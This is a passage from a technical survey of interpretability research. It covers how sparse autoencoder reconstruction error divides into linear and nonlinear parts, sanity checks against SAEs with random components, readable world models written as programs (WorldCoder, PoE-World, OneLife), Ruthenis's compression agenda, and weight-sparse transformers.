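Other structure is curved or needs several dimensions. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. An SAE with four directions, two pointing opposite ways along each axis, can rebuild any point exactly with at most two active features, but neither feature alone represents the time. If the SAE may use only one feature per token, it has to cut the circle into slices. With 8 evenly spaced directions, this leaves 5% of the squared length unexplained on average, and with 16 it leaves 1.3%, but the dictionary still doesn't show that the slices form a circle. In earlier work with other colleagues,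 Engels found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Another group studied small recurrent networks and found "onion-like" representations that do not lie in any linear subspace.

Finally, an SAE makes mistakes with the features it has, as when the encoder in the earlier toy example missed the code in a French comment. It can also let a specific feature replace a general one. An SAE that has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short" could activate both on that word. If it builds the S direction into the "short" feature instead, it can leave the general feature inactive and use one fewer feature. Researchers call this feature absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates it with ten words beginning with S. The general feature is active on seven of them, and other features cover "short", "small" and "sound". The SAE may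 reconstruct all ten perfectly, so absorption need not increase the reconstruction error.

Engels and colleagues combine these possibilities in a model of the activation. It has N true features with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a dense part D, which here includes curved structure:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i y_i + D$$

If the SAE learns the m most common features, with slightly wrong directions $\hat y_i$ and strengths $\hat w_i$, its error has three parts:

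$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{dense}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i y_i-\hat w_i\hat y_i\right)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

Nobody can compute these parts directly, because nobody has a list of the true features.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues therefore looked for an indirect way to separate them. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from a public text collection, and used published SAEs for each model. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation, and they tested it on the rest:

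$$e \approx B h$$

The formula Bh explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error e, depending on the SAE. The predictable part, Bh, is called the linear error, and the remainder, e − Bh, is called the nonlinear error.

The toy example shows why the distinction might matter. If its dictionary had no direction for numbers, the error would always contain the third entry of the activation, which is a linear function of the activation. But the dictionary does have that direction, and the encoder drops it only when its strength is below 0.5. The error in the third entry therefore equals the entry when the entry is small and zero when the entry is large, and no linear formula gives both. So missing features should produce mostly linear error, while an encoder's mistakes should produce mostly nonlinear error. Dense structure can also produce linear error if it lies in directions the dictionary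 does not cover.

The length of the error is even easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Missing features would account for this. Suppose they are at right angles to one another and to everything else in the activation, and each is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. Then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, and

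$$\|e\|^2=\sum_{i>m} w_i^2=\sum_{i>m} s_i w_i=\Big(\sum_{i>m} s_i y_i\Big)^{\!\top} h$$

so a linear formula gives the squared length exactly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, which makes the formula approximate.

B does more than correct for shrinkage, although the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If B corrected only for shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

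### What a larger dictionary can remove

As the dictionary grew, B explained a smaller share of the error, but the error itself also shrank. The nonlinear error as a fraction of the activation's variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx (1-R^2)\,\mathrm{FVU}$$

where R² is the share of the error's variance that B explains. For example, an SAE with an FVU of 30% and an R² of 0.5 has a nonlinear error of 15%. If a larger one has an FVU of 20% and an R² of 0.25, its nonlinear error is still 15%, and all the improvement came from the linear part.

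Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew more than tenfold with the number of active features held fixed. It also stayed roughly constant on individual tokens, and small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error.

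If the pattern continues, larger dictionaries will capture more of the missing features but will never remove the nonlinear error. That would help explain the constant term that Gao and colleagues found in their fits for GPT-4. A curve fitted to the total error in Gemma 2 9B levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error, perhaps the dense part, would remain even in a very large SAE. But all of this is extrapolated from two middle layers. In four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

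Engels and colleagues propose that the nonlinear error is mostly error the SAE introduces, and that the linear error is mostly missing features and dense structure, though their measurements do not show what the nonlinear error is. To test whether the two parts differ, they took one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error explained 41% of the variance, compared with 46% for the one trained on the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences fit the proposal but are small. The nonlinear error also has plenty of structure of its own, since an SAE could explain 41% of it.

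They also built artificial activations from an SAE's own features and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise that stood in for dense structure, and their estimate of the introduced part correlated at 0.90 with the noise that stood in for the SAE's mistakes. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead. The split therefore works only if the missing features resemble the learned ones, which is plausible but unproven.

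Another experiment fits the proposal less well. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of dictionary directions for each activation, using the same number of features. If the encoder's poor choices caused most of the nonlinear error, the search should have reduced that error. The search cut the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. This may be because the learned directions are wrong, which no choice of strengths can repair, or because the search makes many of the same mistakes as the encoder. Much of the nonlinear error may also be real content of the network. Features from the previous layer's SAEs predicted 4–14% of it, so at least a little of it follows from what the network computed earlier.

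### Whether the network uses the error

Leaving out either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error makes the network's predictions worse, even if the SAE created the nonlinear part. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to an SAE reconstruction spliced into Gemma 2 9B, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added.

A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually damaging. It compared each reconstruction with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the network's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as a random point did. At attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Replacing a single token's activation still gave a ratio above 2, so errors building up across tokens were not the cause. Many reconstructions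 did about as much damage as random points, but others did far more. Token frequency made no difference.

According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up experiments found that this effect disappears if the baseline moves the activation along the difference between two other real activations instead of in a random direction. A random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any particular direction that a later layer reads, so most of a random error has little effect on the network. Differences between real activations lie in directions that the network uses.

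The second baseline seems fairer, and it removes the reason to think that SAEs are doing something peculiar. But it also shows that a reconstruction error is about as damaging as an equally large shift towards a different text. We would expect this if the error contained meaningful features, though incorrect strengths for learned features would have a similar effect.

A case study examined subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to prefer a plural verb such as "go", which agrees with "girls" rather than the closer noun "assistants". Researchers had already traced which features and error nodes contribute to this choice. The case study replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages over many sentences, in every layer except the last two. It then measured the model's preference for the correct verb, on a scale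 where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with every feature and error averaged in this way. The score fell to 0.13.

Then the team restored the normal values of about 25 important features in each of layers 18 and 19, including one for plural subjects, and the score rose to about 0.8. The errors in earlier layers therefore mattered mainly because later layers turned them into features that SAEs do capture. The team favors the explanation that the network builds some features over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer doesn't capture the partly built versions. But the errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed in many consecutive layers.

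The errors must have carried information about the particular sentence, because transferring them from one sentence to another pushed the model towards the first sentence's verb form. Removing the errors may also break later layers by giving them unfamiliar inputs, but that can't be the whole explanation. The study did not test whether the information was in the linear or the nonlinear part of the errors, and it covered only one grammatical task.

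The same team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a vector, on SAE errors. At first, these probes were more accurate than probes trained on the whole activation at identifying properties such as whether a statement was true, but this was because the training was poorly tuned. With a better method, the whole activation gave the best results. So the error contains readable information, but the experiment gives no reason to probe it instead of the whole activation.

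### Adding a dense channel to the SAE

If activations have a dense part, researchers could stop forcing the dictionary to represent it. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, add a small channel that handles it separately. In the notation used here, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat h = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec} + U V h$$

where V compresses the activation to r numbers and U expands them back to full size. These r numbers are available on every token, with no sparsity rule. The idea resembles the PC1 bypass of the previous section, but the training chooses the directions and there are more of them.

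Deng and colleagues tested a channel with r = 24 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with two recent SAE designs. Ordinary SAEs often learn some dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens and therefore hard to label. The channel reduced the number of these features by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, it also improved the SAE's scores on tests of how well its features pick out and control known concepts. So SAEs represent some of the dense part instead of leaving it all in the reconstruction error. They do so inefficiently, and this seems to make the rest of the dictionary worse.

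The channel captured mainly the directions along which activations vary most. When Deng and colleagues removed its contribution from the activations, the network's cross-entropy rose 7.5-fold. Removing the 24 largest principal components, which span almost the same directions, raised it only 2.8-fold, and deleting the 787 sparse features most closely aligned with the channel raised it 2.9-fold. The channel also carried information about subject matter. Without it, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the topic of exam questions fell from 98.7% to chance, while deleting 2,048 topic-related sparse features made almost no difference.

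The 7.5-fold rise in loss is too large to come from missing information alone. Gemma 2 2B had a loss of about 3.1 nats in the splice experiments of the previous section, and 7.5 times that is about 23 nats. Guessing evenly over its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give only 12.5 nats. Removing the channel's contribution evidently makes the network confidently wrong, which suggests that later layers depend on this part of the activation to work normally. A dense channel may well be a better description of how the network is organised, but its 24 numbers have no labels, and people would still have to work out what they mean.

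### Whether the explained part is explained correctly

An SAE could reconstruct activations well but explain them badly if its features are not the ones the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. Then they trained four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active features, and counted how many of the true directions each design found.

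When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. One of these designs found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, the Top-k SAE, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover them. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but the Top-k SAE found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%.

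The features the SAEs found were nearly all among the most common. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can miss nearly all the others and still reconstruct the data fairly well. These SAEs had enough dictionary entries for every feature, so dictionary size is not the only reason SAEs miss rare features. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real network, and the advantage of the Top-k design did not carry over to real activations.

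Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had random components. One version fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's weights and trained the directions and thresholds. A third let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found real features, the fully trained SAE should score much better than all three.

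The table gives the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs have 73,728 entries and an average of 160 active features. They use a variant of the Top-k design that selects the largest strengths across a batch of tokens. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a known concept, such as the language of a text, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

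| SAE version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Over all layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the versions with random components in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 of probing accuracy and 20 of 30 of editing. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they conclude that these versions match trained SAEs. Still, random directions kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on the probing test. The feature labels, written by a language model, were also about equally accurate. Another model could use them to tell whether a feature was active on a text 90% of the time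 for the trained SAE and 88% of the time for the one with directions near their random start.

These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because two of the three versions still have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the labels and the probing test depend only on that. A feature with a random direction can therefore have a meaningful label. The version with a random encoder is a stricter check, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its features having labels that were more than 70% accurate.

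Directions that stay "near" their random start are also freer than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so each direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to whatever feature suits it best. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces 0.6 to 0.31. The variance explained fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681, while probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

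The editing test's score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would fail completely on the first part and succeed completely on the second, so it would score about 0.5. The 0.554 for random directions is therefore close to no effect. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained SAE, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether the features at that layer are right.

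Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. They recommend that developers show that new designs clearly outperform versions with random components before claiming to have found a network's real features.

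## World models written as programs, and how well they predict

Programmers wrote the stand-alone world models in SHRDLU and other early AI programs by hand. Today a language model usually writes the code, and a search procedure keeps the parts that match observed data.

### Writing and repairing the code

An agent acts in an environment, usually a game, and records transitions: the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. A language model reads some of these transitions and writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The system then runs the function on the recorded transitions. If a prediction is wrong, the system shows the language model the error and asks for a corrected function.

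WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, models the whole environment as one deterministic program, so the same state and action always give the same prediction.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, give an example of a rule for a platform game. In simplified Python, it looks like this:

```python
def move_left(state, action):
    if action == "LEFT" and state.player.on_platform:
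        state.player.x_velocity = -2
    return state
```

If the player stands on a platform at x = 80 and the action is LEFT, the rule predicts a velocity of −2, which puts the player at x = 78 in the next frame. Anyone who disagrees with the prediction can find the line of code that produced it and change it.

Repair can also work without a language model. The system in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules that follow a few fixed templates. It adds rules to explain any change that no rule predicted, and deletes any rule that predicts a change that doesn't happen. In a small grid world with lava, it settled on 43 rules within 23 steps, and its prediction error fell to zero. It reached the goal on its second attempt, while a standard neural learner needed 129 attempts. Of the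 43 rules, 28 define new concepts, with names such as p2. People have to work out that p2 means "moving", much as they have to label the features of an SAE.

### Combining many small programs

A single program that models the whole environment becomes harder to find as the environment grows, because the search has to get everything right at once. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder produced a program of fewer than 100 lines. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that the program did not account for platforms and ladders, so it predicted that the player could fly. It also included bullets, which the game does not have.

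Their own system, PoE-World, asks a language model for hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. It turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution, with most of the probability on the predicted value and a little on every other value. Then it multiplies the distributions:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

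Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $p_i$ is the distribution from program i, and $\theta_i$ is that program's weight. PoE-World does this separately for each attribute of each object, such as the player's horizontal velocity.

Suppose the velocity can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the player presses LEFT while touching a wall on the left. The rule above has weight 1, and a second rule, under which a wall stops the player, has weight 2.

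| | Velocity −2 | Velocity 0 | Each other velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT rule | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Wall rule | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Combined prediction | 0.010 | 0.989 | 0.0001 |

The wall rule has the greater effect because its weight is larger. With equal weights, −2 and 0 would each get a probability of 0.49. If there is no wall, the wall rule gives all five velocities the same probability, which doesn't affect the product, so −2 keeps its probability of 0.96.

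PoE-World chooses the weights that make the observed transitions most probable and drops programs whose weights fall below a threshold, so it can discard a bad rule without changing the others. The resulting model of Montezuma's Revenge has over 4,000 lines, so although people can read each rule, reading the whole model takes a lot of work.

PoE-World learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. On 1,000 frames of random play, it predicted 76% of the attributes of moving objects correctly, compared with 58% for WorldCoder, and got the whole next observation right 31% of the time, compared with 10%. The study compares prediction accuracy only with WorldCoder, which is also readable, so it does not measure the accuracy gap between readable and neural models. It also compares game scores with PPO, a neural method that learns to act without a world model. After 20 million steps, far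 more data than PoE-World used, PPO beat the opponent in Pong by 17 points, while a planner using PoE-World lost by 12. In Montezuma's Revenge, the planner scored but PPO never did.

### Predicting a game with random events

Atari games are fairly predictable. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used a harder one, the survival game Crafter, in which zombies and other creatures move partly at random. They rebuilt it as Crafter-OO, which gives a program the game's complete state as structured text.

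OneLife learns from a single episode. A language-model agent explores the game, knowing what survival games are generally like but not this game's rules. The system then goes through every transition, finds each attribute that changed, and asks a language model for a law to explain the change. A law has a condition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for the new values of a few attributes. OneLife combines the laws in a weighted product, as PoE-World does, but includes only those whose conditions hold.

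Khan and colleagues tested the models in two ways. In the ranking test, a model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. The other candidates were copies of the true state with an illegal change, such as a tool made without the necessary materials. In the fidelity test, the model generated a next state, and the researchers counted the edits needed to turn it into the true one. The original PoE-World writes rules only for Atari, so the researchers applied its weight-fitting method to OneLife's laws. The results are averages over ten trials.

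| World model | True state ranked first | Mean of 1/rank | Edits needed | Edits as a share of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 | 80.9% |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 | 18.1% |
| PoE-World weighting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 | 7.1% |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 | 5.7% |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 | 5.8% |

OneLife has the best ranking scores, but it puts the true state first less than a fifth of the time. When it misses, the true state typically comes second or third. The game's randomness explains little of this, because most random events are the same in every candidate, so the laws themselves must often be missing or wrong. In the fidelity test, by contrast, even a perfect model would need some edits, because its random zombie moves would often differ from the real ones.

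Khan and colleagues attribute OneLife's improvement over PoE-World partly to noise from rules that give a uniform prediction when they don't apply. This can't be the full explanation, because a uniform factor cancels out of the product, as in the wall example. The difference may come from how the two systems fit their weights. OneLife did better than the PoE-World weighting in 16 of 23 game scenarios, and it identified the better of two plans in all three planning tests. The table compares OneLife only with symbolic or random models, so this study doesn't measure how much accuracy interpretable models lose either.

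### Rules compared with neural networks

*Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model, a set of Python rules, and a hybrid of the two on the same multiple-choice questions about what happens next. One of its three environments is PlanCraft, which is based on crafting items in Minecraft.

In the hybrid, the language model gives each candidate i a probability $p_i$. Each rule j can give the candidate a score $e_{ij}$, normally between −1 and 1, and has a weight $w_j$. The system picks the candidate with the highest value of

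$$\tilde p_i = p_i \exp\!\Big(\gamma \sum_j w_j e_{ij}\Big), \qquad \gamma = 1+\max_k \ln p_k-\min_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so γ is 5.5. A rule with weight 1 that scores the first candidate at −1 reduces its value from 0.90 to 0.004, below the other two. With γ chosen this way, a single rule can override the language model's ranking, however high a probability the model assigns to its top candidate.

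In phase 1 of training, GPT-5-mini writes rules to correct the mistakes of a language model that has not been trained on the task. In phase 2, the researchers train that model, mostly on transitions the rules do not cover, and then revise the rules to correct its remaining mistakes. They used two language models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (one billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (four billion). The table shows average accuracy on PlanCraft.

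| Language model and phase | Language model alone | Rules alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, phase 1 | 66.4% | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, phase 2 | 75.4% | 81.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, phase 1 | 67.9% | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, phase 2 | 85.1% | 77.0% | 88.4% |

In phase 2, the rules score 5.8 points higher than the smaller language model and 8.1 points lower than the larger one, and the hybrid scores higher than both its parts in every row. But the language models in phase 2 were trained on only 35% of the data. When trained on all of it, Qwen3-4B reached 90.1%, better than its hybrid, while Llama-3.2-1B reached only 80.5%.

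The next table gives the accuracy gap in each environment, based on the highest score of each kind of model. ScienceWorld consists of elementary science tasks, and WebShop simulates an online store.

| Environment | Best opaque model | Best rules alone | Accuracy gap | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 90.1% | 81.2% | 8.9 points | 88.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 68.5% | 58.4% | 10.1 points | 71.0% |
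| WebShop | 81.4% | 91.5% | −10.1 points | 92.6% |

In WebShop, where many questions depend on how the site's pages work, the rules predict better than any of the neural models. On questions about searching, for example, the rules scored 100%, while both language models scored 0% even after training on all the data. Rules do worse where the next state depends on many loosely related facts, as in ScienceWorld.

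These gaps are rough estimates. The strongest opaque model in the study was GPT-5-mini, which is far behind the best models of 2026, so the true gaps are probably larger. But the study may also understate how well rules can do alone, because Zhao and colleagues kept a rule only if it improved the hybrid, and never tried to build the best stand-alone set. On the hardest PlanCraft questions, the rules written for Qwen3-4B fell from 66.1% to 45.7% between phases. Someone designing a system to work without a neural network would have no reason to accept such a drop. The hybrid contains an entire language model, which makes it more accurate but means that not all of it is readable.

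In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) started with complete and correct rules for two grid games, which they wrote by hand. One rule, for example, is that an agent moving right enters the next cell unless there is a wall. Only the part of the model that reads the image is a neural network. It learns to recognise agents, walls and lava from labels for whole episodes, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal.

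Once trained, the system recognised almost every object correctly, and its predictions stayed correct over long sequences of moves. LeWorldModel, a purely neural competitor, contained equally accurate information about single images, but its predictions got worse the further ahead they went. Plans made with the readable model solved 100% of the puzzles in one game, compared with 69.1% for LeWorldModel.

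In a variant of the other game where a door opens and closes at every step, the readable model scored 94.9% and LeWorldModel scored 7.2%. But the researchers gave the readable model new rules for the door, while LeWorldModel had learned only about the old one. The experiment shows that a model can be readable without losing accuracy when people already know the rules, but not that a system could discover them.

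### Where the accuracy is lost

**Missing rules.** A system rarely learns a rule about something that never happens in its data. PoE-World correctly predicted 93% of the attributes of moving objects in its demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge, but only 76% in random play, which probably included situations the demonstration did not cover. Its errors in the demonstration must have another cause, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that the game's physics is too complicated for their programs to copy exactly. For example, when the player is about to land, the model predicts only a general downward movement.

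**Missing variables.** Even perfect rules fail if the state leaves out something that matters. Write S for the state, A for the action, X for the next observation and Z for the missing variable. The best program without Z then needs at least

$$I(X; Z \mid S, A)$$

more bits per step to record what happens than the best program with it. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z says about the next observation once S and A are known. If a door alternates between open and closed, a program with no record of the door's last position can only guess, which costs one bit per step. PoE-World reduces the problem by letting every rule use the full history. A rule can then take account of how long the player has been falling, for instance.

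A deterministic program can't represent the probabilities of random events. If a zombie steps towards the player 75% of the time and away 25% of the time, a program that always predicts "towards" is right as often as any program can be. But it gives zero probability to the other 25% of moves, so its average log loss is infinite, compared with 0.81 bits per move for a rule with the correct probabilities. This is probably why WorldCoder did worse than chance in the ranking test on Crafter-OO. If it gets any random detail wrong, it rules out the true state along with all the others. The repair method of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues, which assumes a deterministic world, would delete the rule about the zombie the first time the zombie stepped away.

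PoE-World receives a list of objects from separate software, which the researchers had to adjust for each game, so they tested only two games. Crafter-OO gives OneLife the exact state. The published scores therefore leave out the mistakes a system would make in working out the state from images or text. Andreoni and colleagues' system does read images, but people supply its rules, so none of these systems learns both to identify the state and to predict how it changes.

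A system may lose accuracy because its search fails to find a better program. When Zhao and colleagues used the weaker GPT-5-nano instead of GPT-5-mini to write the rules, the hybrid's average accuracy over the three environments fell from 82.7% to 78.8% with Llama and from 83.7% to 79.3% with Qwen. Andreoni and colleagues found that the network learned nothing from one way of turning their logical rules into a training signal, even though the rules were complete. Losses from failed search are probably already smaller than these figures suggest, and they should shrink as language models get better at writing code. Better code will not reduce losses caused by genuine randomness or unrecorded variables.

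### Ruthenis's plan to get a world model by compression

All of these systems model small, artificial environments. In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) wants a readable model of the world in general, powerful enough to help solve problems such as AI alignment or enhancing human intelligence. It would contain knowledge but have no goals and take no actions. Reading it would be like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook at once, which is hard but within human ability.

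Ruthenis starts his argument from human world models. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand cells and economies by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. He infers that the world itself must allow such descriptions, in which every step is simple once the earlier steps are in place.

Ruthenis then argues that such a description is also the shortest complete one, because it stores whatever many parts share only once, at a higher level. A sufficiently powerful compression process should therefore find it. To keep the result readable, he would measure length in a language people know, such as Python. If the process needed unfamiliar concepts, it would have to define them in Python as briefly as possible, which he expects would give a chain of simple definitions that people could follow. He also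 expects the process to avoid neural networks, because every parameter would add to the length.

Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed. Ruthenis blames the search, since it is hard to improve a symbolic model through a series of small changes. His process only has to produce a symbolic model at the end and could use any method to get there. He divides the work into three problems:

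- **Abstraction-learning** means finding the higher-level thing that a set of low-level variables makes up, such as the cell that a set of molecules forms. He considers the theory well developed.
- **"Truesight"** means recognising a known abstraction when it appears in different data. The front page of a newspaper, for example, is about different events each day. He has a conceptual picture of this problem but no formal statement.
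- **Dataset-assembly** means dividing raw data into sets of examples that share one structure. Learning an abstraction requires many examples of it, but finding the examples requires knowing the abstraction. He has only preliminary ideas about how to break this circle.

Ruthenis hopes to solve these problems in three to five years. The agenda contains no working algorithm or accuracy measurements. He keeps his detailed ideas about compression private because they could help people build more dangerous AI.

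Critics doubt the first step of the argument because, they say, experts in most fields rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, such as a scientist's sense of which project is promising. Ruthenis accepts that people have to reverse-engineer their own intuitions, but points out that everything people consciously know, including all of science, is already in readable form. This is a good reply to the claim that readable world models are impossible, but it doesn't show that the readable part of human knowledge accounts for most of its predictive accuracy.

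### Expressing the gap in bits

A two-part code makes the idea of compression precise. The sender first transmits a model M and then the data D, encoded with the model's predictions. The total length in bits is

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M), \qquad L(D\mid M)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_M(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the cost of correcting its predictions, and it is small if the program gives high probabilities to what really happens. With both models tested on the same T new observations, the accuracy gap is the difference in the second term:

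$$G=\frac{L(D\mid M_{\text{readable}})-L(D\mid M_{\text{opaque}})}{T}$$

G has the same form as a difference in cross-entropy loss, which converts from nats to bits at 1.44 bits per nat. PoE-World and OneLife already fit their weights by minimising L(D | M), so testing a neural model on the same observations could give G. The published percentages and edit counts don't convert into bits without further assumptions.

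Minimising the total length can select the less accurate model. In the following invented example, the readable program is 1,000 times shorter than the network but needs 0.1 more bits per observation.

| | Model length (bits) | Bits per observation | Total for 1 million observations | Total for 1 billion observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable program | 80,000 | 0.50 | 580,000 | 500.1 million |
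| Neural network | 80 million | 0.40 | 80.4 million | 480 million |

With an accuracy gap of 0.1 bits per observation, the readable program gives the shorter code for a million observations, and the network gives the shorter code for a billion. The two codes are equally long at about 800 million. The length of the parameter list therefore rules out neural networks only if the data are limited or if some readable program predicts almost as well. Ruthenis in effect assumes that such a program exists.

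A sender can also use a network without listing its parameters by transmitting the training code. The receiver trains the network on the data decoded so far, then uses it to decode the next piece. This program can be short and written in plain Python, but people who read it learn nothing about the world, so measuring length in Python is not enough to exclude neural networks. An even shorter program may state the world's structure explicitly, but nobody has shown that it does.

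### The objection from program induction

WorldCoder and PoE-World belong to program induction, the field of finding programs that explain a set of data. In the discussion of *Research Agenda*, a researcher with a paper in the field objected that the plan seems to need "a major revolution in or even a complete solution to program induction".

Ruthenis replied that a problem can look impossible from one field and manageable from another. His example was travelling at 120 km/h, which before the car would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. He plans to draw on information theory, recent deep learning and research into natural abstractions instead of improving existing program-induction tools.

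The critic answered that program-induction researchers have used neural methods for years and proposed hierarchical representations for decades, and asked whether research on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm. Ruthenis welcomed the question but said he would answer it privately. In public, he explained why a new approach could succeed but did not identify one that does, so the objection stands for now.

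Another commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis accepts this but compares his world model to Wikipedia, which is easy to use despite being far too large to memorise, because readers look up only what they need. This seems right, since a long program can consist of short, separate parts. But the theorem still means that L(M) would be large, and people could check only a small part of the model at a time.

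One critic guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a world model taken from a future GPT-10, and as clear to people as their own understanding of the world, would be about as useful as GPT-6.

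## Language models built to be interpretable, and the opaque parts that restore accuracy

The readable world models in the previous section mostly predict game states, so their errors are hard to compare with what a sparse autoencoder loses. Other researchers build readable structure into a language model. Such a model still predicts tokens, so its accuracy gap is its extra cross-entropy over an ordinary language model, measured in nats per token, as splice loss is.

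### Transformers with nearly all weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, so tracing a behaviour back through the network soon leads to most of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which has the same lead author as the study of GPT-4's SAE. They trained small transformers on Python code and kept all but a small share of the weights at zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

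Each training step first updates all the weights as usual, including those at zero. It then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two weights and the update leaves it with 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the step keeps 0.8 and 0.4. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with all weights in use, and the number kept falls over the first half of the run.

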